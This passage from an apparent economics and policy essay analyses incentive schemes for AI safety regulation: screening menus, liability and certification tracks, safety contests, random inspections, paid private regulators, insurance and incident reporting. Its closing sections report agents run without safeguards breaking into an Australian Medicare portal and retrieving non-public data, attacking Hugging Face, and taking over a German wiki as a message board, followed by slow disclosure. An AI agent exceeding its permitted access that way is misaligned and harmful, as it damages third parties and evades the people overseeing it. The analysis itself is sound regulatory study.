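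Misjudging the developers' costs can do more damage. If the high-cost developer's θ is really 3, reaching q = 4.1 costs it about 25.7, so it will refuse a contract that pays 17.1. Under the graded charge, it would instead choose q = 4, which is efficient for θ = 3, and would stay if deployment were worth at least 84 to it. A regulator that is unsure of costs and deals with profitable developers therefore has a good reason to prefer the charge to a menu of tailored contracts.

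Finally, developers have to trust the regulator not to use what it learns against them. Laffont and Tirole's 1986 result covers a single period, but as they pointed out in 1988, regulators and firms usually deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the state pays, and the low-cost developer reveals itself in the first year and earns its rent of 8.6. In the second year the regulator knows the developer's costs and can pay it exactly 42.6 for the same work, leaving it no rent. If the developer had posed as a high-cost one, it would have earned 8.6 in both years. So it will pose as one unless it believes the regulator will offer the same menu again.

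A law could make that promise credible by fixing the menu for several years. But the cost of testing AI systems could change a great deal in that time, and the regulator would still be bound by contracts based on the old figures.

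## Menus and contests in practice

A screening menu has to reward developers that choose the harder contract, but the reward need not be cash. A regulator could charge them lower fees, review their models faster, ask for fewer reports, or protect them from some lawsuits.

In the example with two developers, going from a safety level of 6 to 12 costs the low-cost developer 54 more and the high-cost developer 108 more. If the extra reward for level 12 is worth between 54 and 108 to both, the low-cost developer will choose level 12 and the high-cost developer will choose level 6. A rebate of 60 is worth 60 to both, but the value of a release two months earlier depends on what each developer would earn in those months. If the low-cost developer would earn 40 and the high-cost developer 120, each will choose the contract meant for the other. A regulator that rewards developers with privileges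 therefore has to guess what those privileges are worth to each developer, as well as what safety costs.

Privileges can also reduce safety. A faster review may be less careful, lighter reporting gives the regulator less information, and protection from lawsuits removes a reason to take care. A regulator can also only waive burdens that exist. None of the three American state laws makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model, so regulators cannot offer faster approval as a reward under those laws.

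In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) suggests other rewards, including priority in government purchasing, quicker security clearances and a presidential medal for safety research. He points to an American workplace-safety program whose members get a flag and a listing on the regulator's website. Their injury rates are about half the industry average. The program may not have caused the low rates, since safe employers are probably more likely to join. But a screening scheme only needs the right companies to join.

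Arbel also proposes tax credits, which are close to cash, for safety research. He argues that developers would be irrational to disguise capability research as safety research for a modest credit. But Chinese manufacturers relabelled about a quarter of their reported R&D to get a tax cut, which suggests that developers might find it worthwhile.

### Fryer's two tracks

In March 2026 Fryer proposed a menu that relies on privileges and burdens instead of payments. He worries that broad rules can backfire, and says he works with companies that abandoned fairer hiring algorithms because of the legal exposure. He would instead let developers choose between two regulatory tracks. On one, a developer gets lighter compliance duties for opening itself fully to a certified auditor. On the other, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable for harm, even if it was careful, with penalties that match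 the cost to society.

Summaries of the article differ on which track carries strict liability. The menu makes sense only if strict liability applies to the track without the auditor. If transparent developers faced both the auditor and strict liability, nobody would choose their track.

An invented example shows how the sorting should work. Suppose an accident would cost society $100 billion, and the chance of causing one each year is 0.1 percent for a safe developer and 1 percent for a risky one. The audit costs $50 million. The auditor always detects the risky developer, which then loses its permission to deploy, worth $2 billion. The table shows each developer's expected cost for the year, in millions of dollars.

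| | Audit track | Liability track, developer can pay in full | Liability track, developer has $5 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| Risky developer | 2,050 | 1,000 | 50 |

If both developers can pay in full, the safe one chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, as intended. The risky developer also bears the whole expected cost of its accidents, so it has a good reason to become safer.

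With assets of $5 billion, the risky developer still chooses liability, and now the safe one does too. Limited liability means a company can pay no more than its assets, which makes the liability track so cheap that neither developer accepts an audit. The regulator can't tell from their choices which one is risky, and the risky developer expects to pay only a twentieth of the harm it causes. In this example, the safe developer prefers the audit only if its assets exceed $50 billion.

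If the auditor detects risky developers less than 47.5 percent of the time, a risky developer that could pay in full would rather risk the audit. It would then get the lighter rules meant for safe developers.

The tracks also depend on developers knowing their own risk. A start-up training its first large model might honestly but wrongly believe it is safe and choose the audit. The audit would still help if it found the problem in time, but the start-up's choice would not have revealed anything about its risk.

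### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes letting developers choose whether to accept outside scrutiny. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that opt in, and audit them every year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when someone else misuses their models.

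The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

Ball argues that misuse lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the safety standards, in whatever order cases happened to come up. Lawyers' fees and other costs also take about half of the money awarded in tort cases.

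The main difference from Fryer's proposal is that Fryer would make developers that refuse scrutiny strictly liable, while Ball would leave them under existing law. The protection from lawsuits that Ball offers is therefore worth only as much as a developer expects those lawsuits to cost. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software developers have generally been hard to sue, but warns that this may change. If developers remain hard to sue, the protection is worth little, and the reputation that comes with certification may matter more to them.

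The reward may also appeal to the wrong developers. In the example above, suppose that the accidents result from misuse and that courts would hold the developers liable. If each has $5 billion in assets, protection from liability would save the risky developer $50 million a year, ten times the $5 million it would save the safe one. Certification separates the two only if meeting the standard costs the risky developer more than $50 million a year and the safe one less than $5 million, which depends largely on how strict the private bodies are.

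Ball anticipates that many developers might choose a lenient body. If the government revoked that body's license, all of its clients would lose their protection, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid it. But the threat is more credible against a small body than a large one, because a commission might hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits over one client's accident.

He also suggests weaker versions. For example, the full protection might cover only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, certified developers could be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless a victim showed otherwise, or they could have no protection at all. This would preserve liability for the worst incidents, but developers are least likely to be able to pay the damages for those.

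California's SB 813 offers much less, since an audit is only evidence that a court can consider. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) gives some theoretical support for keeping liability alongside testing. It finds that mandatory testing alone does not produce the best outcome for society, but that combining it with liability comes close when tests are cheap, even if developers have limited liability.

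### A contest for the safer model

A regulator could also make developers compete for a reward. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) starts with a rule that a model must reach a minimum level of compliance before deployment.

A bare threshold gives developers no reason to exceed it, at least if permission to deploy is all they get from safety. Suppose passing requires $50 million of safety work, and deployment is worth $80 million to the developer. If it spends $49 million, the model fails and it loses the money. If it spends $50 million, it makes a profit of $30 million. Spending $51 million would reduce the profit to $29 million, so it spends exactly $50 million. A developer that values deployment at $45 million does not enter.

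The contest adds a second stage. The regulator randomly pairs the models that pass, and the developer of the safer model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster deployment. The other developer can still deploy. Neither can recover the money it spent on safety, which makes the contest an all-pay auction.

Let p be the cost of just passing, and v what the premium is worth to a particular developer. F(v) is the share of developers for whom the premium is worth v or less. In equilibrium, the developer spends:

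p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Developers that value the premium more spend more, so F(v) is also the chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. The developer therefore expects to win v·F(v). It keeps the integral as profit and spends the rest on extra safety work.

Suppose developers value the premium at anywhere from $0 to $10 million, with every value equally likely. The formula then simplifies to p + v²/20, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $10 million spends $5 million more than it needs to pass, while one that values it at $4 million spends $0.8 million more. The average extra spending is about $1.7 million, half of what developers expect to win on average.

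Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raises compliance by about 20 percent and participation by about 15 percent compared with a bare threshold. These gains come from simulations that assume distributions for the value of deployment and of the premium. The compliance gain is an increase in developers' spending. The participation gain mostly disappears when passing is very cheap or very expensive, because nearly all developers then enter, or nearly all stay out, under both rules.

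In this model, each developer privately knows how much it values deployment and the premium, but the cost of reaching a given level of compliance is the same for everyone. The contest therefore does not screen developers by cost. If costs did differ, the regulator couldn't tell whether a developer won because its compliance costs were low or because it valued the premium highly.

The contest could still be useful to a regulator that does not care why a model is safer, but it would be less reliable in a small industry. With four developers, the best two models could easily be paired with each other, leaving the second-best with nothing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times or dividing the premium according to rank. Neither change would stop a few companies that know each other well from all settling for the minimum.

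The regulator would also need to rank models by safety. Bornstein and colleagues test the link between cost and compliance on image classifiers, which became fairer between racial groups as the training data became more balanced. Ranking two language models by their risk of causing a catastrophe is much harder.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

Developers benefit from safety beyond gaining permission to deploy if accidents are bad for business, as in Tsoy's model of a provider and the companies that build products on its AI model. A required safety level for those companies raises safety if it is higher than what they would choose anyway, and otherwise changes nothing.

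Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues found for weak safety floors. The results differ partly because the two models treat costs differently and partly because Tsoy includes competition and bargaining over fees.

When audits hold the provider to a minimum level of safety, the companies downstream do less safety work themselves, but the combined level of safety never falls. Fines for accidents raise safety and reduce profits, so they may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the regulator has to fund them, perhaps by taxing the same companies.

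Who receives the subsidy also matters. If the downstream companies already do some safety work, a modest subsidy to the provider achieves little, because the companies cut back as the provider does more. Subsidizing the companies instead works better. If they do no safety work, the subsidy should go to the provider.

Providers invest more in safety when they charge a subscription than when they charge per unit of text. Usage fees raise customers' production costs, so customers use the model less, which leaves less profit for the provider and customer to share. A regulator seeking safer models might therefore look at pricing as well as testing.

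These results leave out catastrophic risks and assume perfect enforcement, with an audit that has a fixed cost and no side effects. The downstream companies all have the same costs, so the model can't show whether a menu would do better than a single fine or subsidy.

### What British energy companies chose

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used menus to deal with hidden costs. It sets how much the companies that own gas pipes and power lines can collect from customers. A company that persuades Ofgem it needs £110 million and then spends £100 million can keep part of the difference, so it has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

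Ofgem's answer was the Information Quality Incentive. Each company submitted a forecast of its spending, and Ofgem compared this with its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend. The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015) describes how the ratio between the two figures determined three things:

- the share of any saving the company could keep, and of any overrun it had to bear
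- the company's spending allowance, which gave Ofgem's estimate a weight of 75 percent and the company's forecast 25 percent
- an upfront reward or penalty.

A company that forecast lower spending kept a larger share of any savings and received a better upfront payment, but got a smaller allowance. The table shows the result for an electricity company that expects to spend 100, the amount Ofgem considers efficient, and then spends that amount.

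| Company's forecast | Gain before the upfront payment | Upfront payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The upfront payment makes a truthful forecast the company's best choice, whereas without it the company would do best by forecasting 130. Ofgem set the payments so that telling the truth was best whatever a company expected to spend. But the reward for honesty was small, since exaggerating by 10 percent cost this company only 0.2.

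In 2014, the electricity distributors' forecasts were all higher than Ofgem's estimates. For the five groups that went through the full process, the forecasts ended up 3.8 to 13.4 percent above the estimates. None of these groups would have received an upfront reward on the original terms.

Ofgem had planned for a company to break even if its forecast matched Ofgem's estimate and it spent that amount. After the companies had submitted their plans, Ofgem moved the break-even point to 2.9 percent above its estimate so that the best performers would get something. It wanted to reward companies whose information had helped it compare costs. Yet in 2013 it had rejected calls to relax the terms, arguing that this would pay every company more without changing its incentives. British Gas, which supplies energy to households, challenged the new break-even point. A more generous payment could not improve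 forecasts that Ofgem already had, though it might encourage companies to expect similar generosity next time.

Ofgem also tried faster review as a reward. Distributors with the best plans could settle about eight months before the others. They received 2.5 percent of their total spending upfront and could keep 70 percent of any savings, compared with 53 to 57 percent for the other groups in Ofgem's draft decision. Because these distributors were offered money as well as a faster review, it is hard to tell how much the faster review was worth to them.

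### Why Ofgem changed course

By 2018 Ofgem was dissatisfied with both the menu and the faster review. Its workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), show that companies' forecasts had been consistently higher than their expected costs, by as much as 23 percent in one group. Real savings could explain some of the gap, but Ofgem thought companies might also have inflated their forecasts.

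One reason was that companies lost little under the menu by exaggerating their forecasts. In gas distribution, a company that forecast costs of £105 million and spent £85 million got only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast £85 million. Ofgem considered a steeper menu that would have raised the difference to £2 million. But then a fairly small disagreement about costs could have led to a severe penalty for a company, even if Ofgem's estimate was wrong.

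The menu was also needlessly complicated. Giving the company's forecast a weight of 25 percent encouraged the company to exaggerate it, so Ofgem had to adjust the upfront payments to cancel the effect. Ofgem showed that it could have offered exactly the same rewards and penalties without this weighting.

Ofgem's slides also described a scheme in which a company's share of savings depends on how much of its spending Ofgem can estimate independently, rather than on the company's choices. If Ofgem can estimate £600 million out of £1 billion, and the share is 50 percent for that part and zero for the rest, the overall share is 30 percent. Oxera (2020) reports that Ofgem proposed a similar approach for electricity distributors, with sharing rates based on its confidence in the costs. Ofgem added a separate Business Plan Incentive to reward good plans.

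Not all the companies welcomed the change. According to Utility Week, SP Energy Networks preferred to improve the old menu, and Northern Gas Networks called the new assessment of plans "highly subjective", pointing out that a company could be penalized for an ambitious proposal that Ofgem rejected but not for a cautious one. The Business Plan Incentive remains part of Ofgem's latest price controls (Oxera, 2025).

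An AI regulator would have trouble using either menus or contests because it would start without years of spending records or a group of firms doing much the same job. Ofgem had both when it regulated 14 electricity distributors, and it still struggled to estimate their costs.

### Ofwat's simpler table

Ofgem's slides also describe a different menu, which Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, used in its 2019 price review. Ofwat made its own estimate of efficient spending, here set at 100. A company's forecast determined only how it would share savings and overruns with customers.

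| Company's forecast | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of savings it keeps | 65% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Share of overruns it bears | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

This encourages companies to forecast low rather than honestly. A company that expects to spend 110 loses 6 if it says so, but only 5 if it forecasts 100 or less. A company that expects to spend 90 gains 6 if it says so, but 6.5 if it forecasts 80. Every company does at least as well with the lowest forecast in the table as with any other, so the regulator can't use the menu alone to tell which companies have low costs. Ofgem recognized that Ofwat used its approach to encourage ambitious forecasts, while Ofgem used its own menu to encourage accurate ones.

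A company might still hesitate to forecast 80 if it thought Ofwat would respond by lowering its own estimate. Suppose Ofwat cut that estimate from 100 to 99. The company that spent 90 would then keep 65 percent of 9, or about 5.9, less than the 6 it would have got with an honest forecast.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*. A company that reveals low costs faces tougher terms next time, so it has a reason to hide them now. Ofgem worried about the same effect in Ofwat's approach, and asked companies whether they would still submit low forecasts if the regulator might use them to set lower allowances.

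This problem with the state-funded menu also arises when developers pay for their own safety work. Under the menu with payments of 27, the low-cost developer's burden is 45 a year. Once the regulator knows the developer's type, it can require the same safety level of 12 without the rebate, which raises the burden to 72. If the menu would otherwise have run for five years, a developer that reveals its type in the first year loses 27 in each of the next four, or 108 in total.

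The regulator could add 108 to the first year's rebate, making it 135, but this might attract the high-cost developer. Reaching a safety level of 12 costs that developer 144, so after the rebate it would bear only 9 in the first year. If deployment is worth 72 a year, it could collect the rebate, make 63, and leave the market before the tougher terms began. Under the contract meant for it, it would make only 9 a year, or 45 over five years.

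The ratchet is weaker when the tougher terms apply to everyone. Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to test for a dangerous ability, and European authorities start to treat it as the state of the art. The developer has to keep running the test, but its rivals have to adopt it too, perhaps at greater cost, so the developer may even lobby for the stricter rule.

A regulator can also base each company's terms mainly on what the others do. Ofgem used comparisons across the industry in its estimates for electricity distributors, so a single company had less influence over its own target. With only four or five frontier developers, each would have much more influence over the average, and their models may differ too much for one developer's testing costs to be a fair target for another.

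## Penalties for harm and random inspections

Making developers pay for harm that occurs, through lawsuits or fines, does not require a regulator to estimate their costs or rank their models by safety, as menus and contests do, because each developer decides for itself which precautions are worth taking.

A precaution that costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent prevents $100 million in expected harm. A developer that would have to pay for the whole harm saves that $100 million in expectation, so it takes the precaution. If the precaution would cost another developer $150 million, that developer skips it, which is also the right decision for society. The regulator does not need to know either developer's cost.

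But a developer with $2 billion of assets cannot pay more than $2 billion, whatever a court orders. The precaution saves it 1 percent of that, or $20 million, so the developer does not spend the $50 million. It would need at least $5 billion of assets for the precaution to save as much as it cost.

### Harm that is rare, enormous or hard to attribute

Limited liability matters most for rare harms, because a rare harm is only worth worrying about if it is very large. The expected harm in each row below is $100 million a year.

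| Yearly chance of harm | Size of the harm | Expected payment by a developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 percent | $10 billion | $20 million |
| 0.01 percent | $1 trillion | $0.2 million |

Limited assets can also encourage care. If a developer expects an accident to bankrupt it, the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims after the accident, so safety work is slightly cheaper for it. This effect is tiny when harm is unlikely. In the example, spending $50 million leaves the developer with $1.95 billion to lose instead of $2 billion, which at a 1 percent chance of harm reduces its expected loss by $0.5 million. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that companies took too little care when they could not pay for the harm.

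Whether AI developers could pay depends on the company and the accident. Trout considers a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily, and the smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases in mid-2025, and both have grown a great deal since. A large catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay.

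Victims also have to prove that the developer was responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how a developer could argue in its defence that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent did, or that a user who jailbroke the model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards) broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow the jailbreak defence only for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a developer could benefit from its own weak safeguards.

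If victims had a one in four chance of winning, the precaution would save even a developer with $10 billion only $25 million in expected damages. Courts could multiply damages by four to make up for the cases that victims lose, but the developer could not pay the $40 billion it would then owe.

### Paying for safety and inspecting at random

A regulator can check whether the developer took the precaution instead of waiting for harm. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a principal who pays a company for its work and can inspect it at random. The company chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. An inspection reveals only whether the company took that step. The company loses its payment if an inspector finds that it skipped the step, or if skipping the step leads to harm.

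Let T be the expected payment, c the cost of the ordinary work and k the cost of the safety step. If the company skips the step, harm occurs with probability α. The principal inspects with probability β. The company's expected payoff is:

- with the safety step: T − c − k
- without it: (1 − β)(1 − α)T − c

A company that skips the step collects its payment only if the inspector doesn't catch it and no accident occurs. For a given amount of ordinary work, c cancels out, so the company takes the step when T − k is at least (1 − β)(1 − α)T.

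Suppose the payment is 100, the safety step costs 5 and the probability of harm is 1 percent. Without inspections, the company gets 95 if it takes the step and expects 99 if it doesn't, both before the cost of ordinary work, so it skips the step. With inspections, it takes the step if 95 ≥ 99(1 − β), so β must be at least about 4 percent.

The principal could instead raise the payment, so that the company has more to lose from an accident. Without inspections, the payment would have to be at least k/α, or 500. But in Fallah and Jordan's contracts, the payment is a share of the principal's reward from the work, so it cannot exceed that reward. They prove that without inspections, no such contract gets the company to take the safety step if α is less than k divided by the largest expected reward.

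| Probability of harm if the company skips the step | Payment needed without inspections | Inspection probability needed with a payment of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 500 | 4.0 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 5,000 | 4.9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 50,000 | 5.0 percent |

As harm becomes rarer, the payment needed grows without limit, but the inspection probability never exceeds 5 percent, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the payment. An inspector can find a missing precaution even if it has not hurt anyone.

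For an AI developer, the payment could be the value of permission to deploy, which the regulator withdraws after a failed inspection. In the example with two developers, the low-cost one spends 72 to reach the efficient safety level and the high-cost one spends 36. If deployment is worth 720 to each, and harm is too rare to influence them, the regulator has to inspect the low-cost developer at least 10 percent of the time and the high-cost one at least 5 percent. (This leaves out fees and rebates, and assumes each developer does either all the work or none of it.)

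These percentages are low because the model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that a company loses its whole payment when they catch it. If inspectors missed half of the skipped steps, the 4 percent in the first example would become 8 percent. If the regulator would take away only a tenth of the payment, it would have to inspect about 40 percent of the time. A 4 percent chance each year also means that each developer is inspected once every 25 years on average, which is too rare to make the threat credible. A regulator with few developers to watch would do better to inspect a random sample of each one's safety steps before every major release.

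### When safety costs more

If safety work becomes more expensive and the payment stays the same, the regulator needs more inspections. When the cost of the step rises from 5 to 6, the inspection probability has to rise from about 4 to 5 percent. But if the payment also rises from 100 to 150, the company has more to lose, and 3 percent is enough.

Fallah and Jordan find that when the safety step becomes more expensive, the company's share of the reward under the best contract never falls, while the best inspection probability can rise or fall. When inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects no more often and pays at least as much. An AI regulator can therefore partly replace inspections by making permission to deploy more valuable, but only if it is prepared to withdraw that permission.

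Fallah and Jordan also consider a principal with few inspectors and many companies. The companies are identical except that half are more expensive to inspect. If there are enough companies, the principal never inspects the expensive half and gives them larger payments instead. A company therefore gains by making itself hard to inspect. A developer could do this by keeping poor records or scattering its test logs across several systems.

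In this result, the uninspected companies still take the safety step because a large enough payment is assumed to make them do so. With catastrophic AI risks, harm may be too rare for payments to have this effect. A regulator that skipped the expensive inspections would then pay more and get less safety. It could prevent this by charging developers for their own inspections and setting a standard format for test records.

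### Who inspects the inspectors

A government may not have enough experts to inspect AI developers itself. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, it would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Competition among these regulators might lead them to find better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay the private regulators.

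In one model, a private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. In the main example, a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time but earns 1 less than a careless regulator, which never catches any. Companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide whether to develop AI safely. The difficult case is a company that develops AI safely only under a careful regulator.

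If the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, regulators learn to be careless and companies learn to be unsafe. A careful regulator catches nobody because its clients behave safely, so it pays for its tools but earns no bounty.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant" incentives, in which the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns when the payment is 1.2 and its clients adjust their behaviour to its quality.

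| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

The vigilant payment has to be larger than 1, the extra cost of being careful. It has to be larger still if careless regulators sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck, because those regulators then keep the payment more often.

Even vigilant incentives do not keep every regulator careful. If all the companies behave well, a careless regulator still keeps its payment and saves the cost of the tools. Some regulators then become complacent, and unsafe development can return. Larger payments would make more regulators careful, but Bova and colleagues warn that they could also slow companies whose work carries little risk. They consider that a minor concern if the harm to outsiders is large.

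The government also has to find out which unsafe companies the private regulators missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it found only some of them, a careless regulator would sometimes keep its payment. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 percent of the missed cases to make carefulness worthwhile, but with a payment of 10, only 10 percent. This is the same trade-off between payment and inspection as in Fallah and Jordan, one level up.

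Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies. Private regulators can reduce the number of inspections it has to do, but it must still be able to do them well. The model's numbers also warrant caution, because it has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying whoever is doing well, while the frontier industry has a few large companies that plan ahead.

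Existing audit rules are weaker than a vigilant incentive because a Californian auditor that follows every rule can keep its registration even if it misses a dangerous model. A government could assign auditors at random to make it harder for developers to pick lenient ones, but developers would then have less reason to look for good ones.

### Insurance

If a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the law can require it to buy insurance. In the earlier example, the developer has $2 billion of assets and can take a $50 million precaution. If it had to insure the other $8 billion of possible harm, a premium that just covered the expected loss would be $160 million, or $80 million with the precaution. The precaution would also reduce the developer's expected payment from its own assets by $20 million, so it would save the developer $100 million in total, the same as it saves society.

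However, the insurer has to be able to see whether the developer takes the precaution. If it charges the same premium either way, the developer saves only $20 million by taking the precaution, the same as without insurance. If that policy also covers the full $10 billion, the developer saves nothing, so insurance has made the problem worse through another form of moral hazard.

*Acting with AI* (2026) discusses insurance and compensation funds as ways to pay victims without settling every question of fault. It says that insurance alone risks moral hazard unless the law ties liability to what the developer did to verify and constrain its system. Some compensation funds do not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The American fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, which an oil company cannot reduce by being careful.

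Trout finds that insurers do most to reduce harm when they specialise in one industry or when their customers own them. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what they find. A general insurer in a competitive market has less reason to do this. To win customers, it may set premiums too low, and its rivals can use any safety research it pays for.

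An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than it should have, and courts usually judge this by common practice in the industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore reduce its claims by keeping the standard of common practice low. Under strict liability, the insurer gains from any precaution that prevents enough harm.

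Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialist insurer or one that the developers own together. The law would bar developers from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because they would be paying premiums to themselves. A broader requirement with a limit of about $100 million would be easier for insurers to meet, but it would mostly cover accidents that developers could already afford.

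The main obstacle is the limited supply of insurance. No company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, and existing policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure. For a new catastrophic risk with no record of past losses, insurers might refuse cover or charge more than 10 percent of the policy limit each year. On $8 billion of cover, that would be over $800 million a year, five times the fair premium in the example. If taking a precaution did not lower the premium, the developer would pay a great deal for insurance and still have little reason to take the precaution.

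Insurers have also been better at pricing dangers they had thought about than at noticing new ones. They price nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 caught them unprepared, and affordable terrorism cover became scarce afterwards.

### Making rivals share the bill

Under the main version of Friedman's proposal, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and the other frontier developers would cover the remaining damages. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

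For example, suppose the developer with $2 billion has four equally risky rivals, each able to pay $2 billion. If the $10 billion harm occurs, each rival owes $2 billion. The $50 million precaution would cut each rival's expected bill from $40 million to $20 million, saving the four rivals $80 million in total. The developer itself would save only $20 million, which is $30 million less than the precaution costs. The rivals could pay that $30 million between them and still save $50 million.

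They would need to know that the precaution exists and check that the developer took it, which could mean showing trade secrets to competitors. Each would also prefer the other three to pay. Friedman expects developers to make safety agreements, share tools and perhaps set up a joint insurer. He suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law to remove any doubt that it is legal.

Making the responsible developer pay first limits moral hazard, because the developer still loses everything before its rivals contribute. But Friedman thinks bankruptcy could be counterproductive if the developer is doing valuable safety research or if a less scrupulous company would buy its assets. The law could instead make rivals contribute once damages exceed a fixed sum and treat their money as a loan to the developer.

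His formula for riskiness is a weak point. Computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size, so a careful developer with a large model could owe more than a careless one with a small model. Including audit results would reward care more directly, if the audits were reliable.

Shared liability also gives a developer's rivals little to fear if courts rarely hold the developer itself responsible. It would also give rivals a new reason to keep quiet about any evidence they uncovered against the developer, since they might have to help pay the damages.

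### When penalties discourage reports

Regulators can learn from incidents only if developers report them. If reporting leads to a penalty, a developer that finds a hidden incident has a reason not to report it.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in fines and lost business, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident. If discovery would also cost the developer $20 million, hiding the incident costs it only $2 million on average. To make reporting the better choice, the regulator would need to add a penalty of more than $180 million for concealment. If the regulator could reduce the cost of reported incidents alone to $5 million, an added penalty of more than $30 million would be enough. But leniency also reduces what an accident costs the developer, so developers would take less care to prevent accidents. One compromise is to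 waive the fine for a prompt report but leave victims' claims for damages intact.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small for this purpose. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent, a developer facing a single fine of that size would be better off reporting only if the report cost it less than about $110,000.

Penalties based on the number of reports also punish developers for searching. A developer that has 10 incidents and finds 8 of them will report twice as many as one that has 20 and finds 4.

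OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how long a report can take to arrive. The company had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

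| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach on June 19 (Australian time) to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency noticing it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the agency taking the portal offline | 5 days |
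| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

OpenAI had sent the email to an address for tips from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

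The case does not prove that fear of penalties delayed the report, because OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for most of that time. It found the incident while reviewing old agent runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A reporting deadline that started at discovery would not have shortened the weeks before discovery, and might give a developer a reason to search slowly. Searching is also expensive, and OpenAI said its wider review was costing more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations of incidents.

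Another case offers stronger evidence of reluctance to disclose. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also acknowledged a need for more transparency about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

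The organisation harmed by an incident may also want to keep it quiet. After the Medicare breach, the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise it without mutual agreement. If a rule relies on victims to expose what developers conceal, incidents that embarrass both sides could go unreported.

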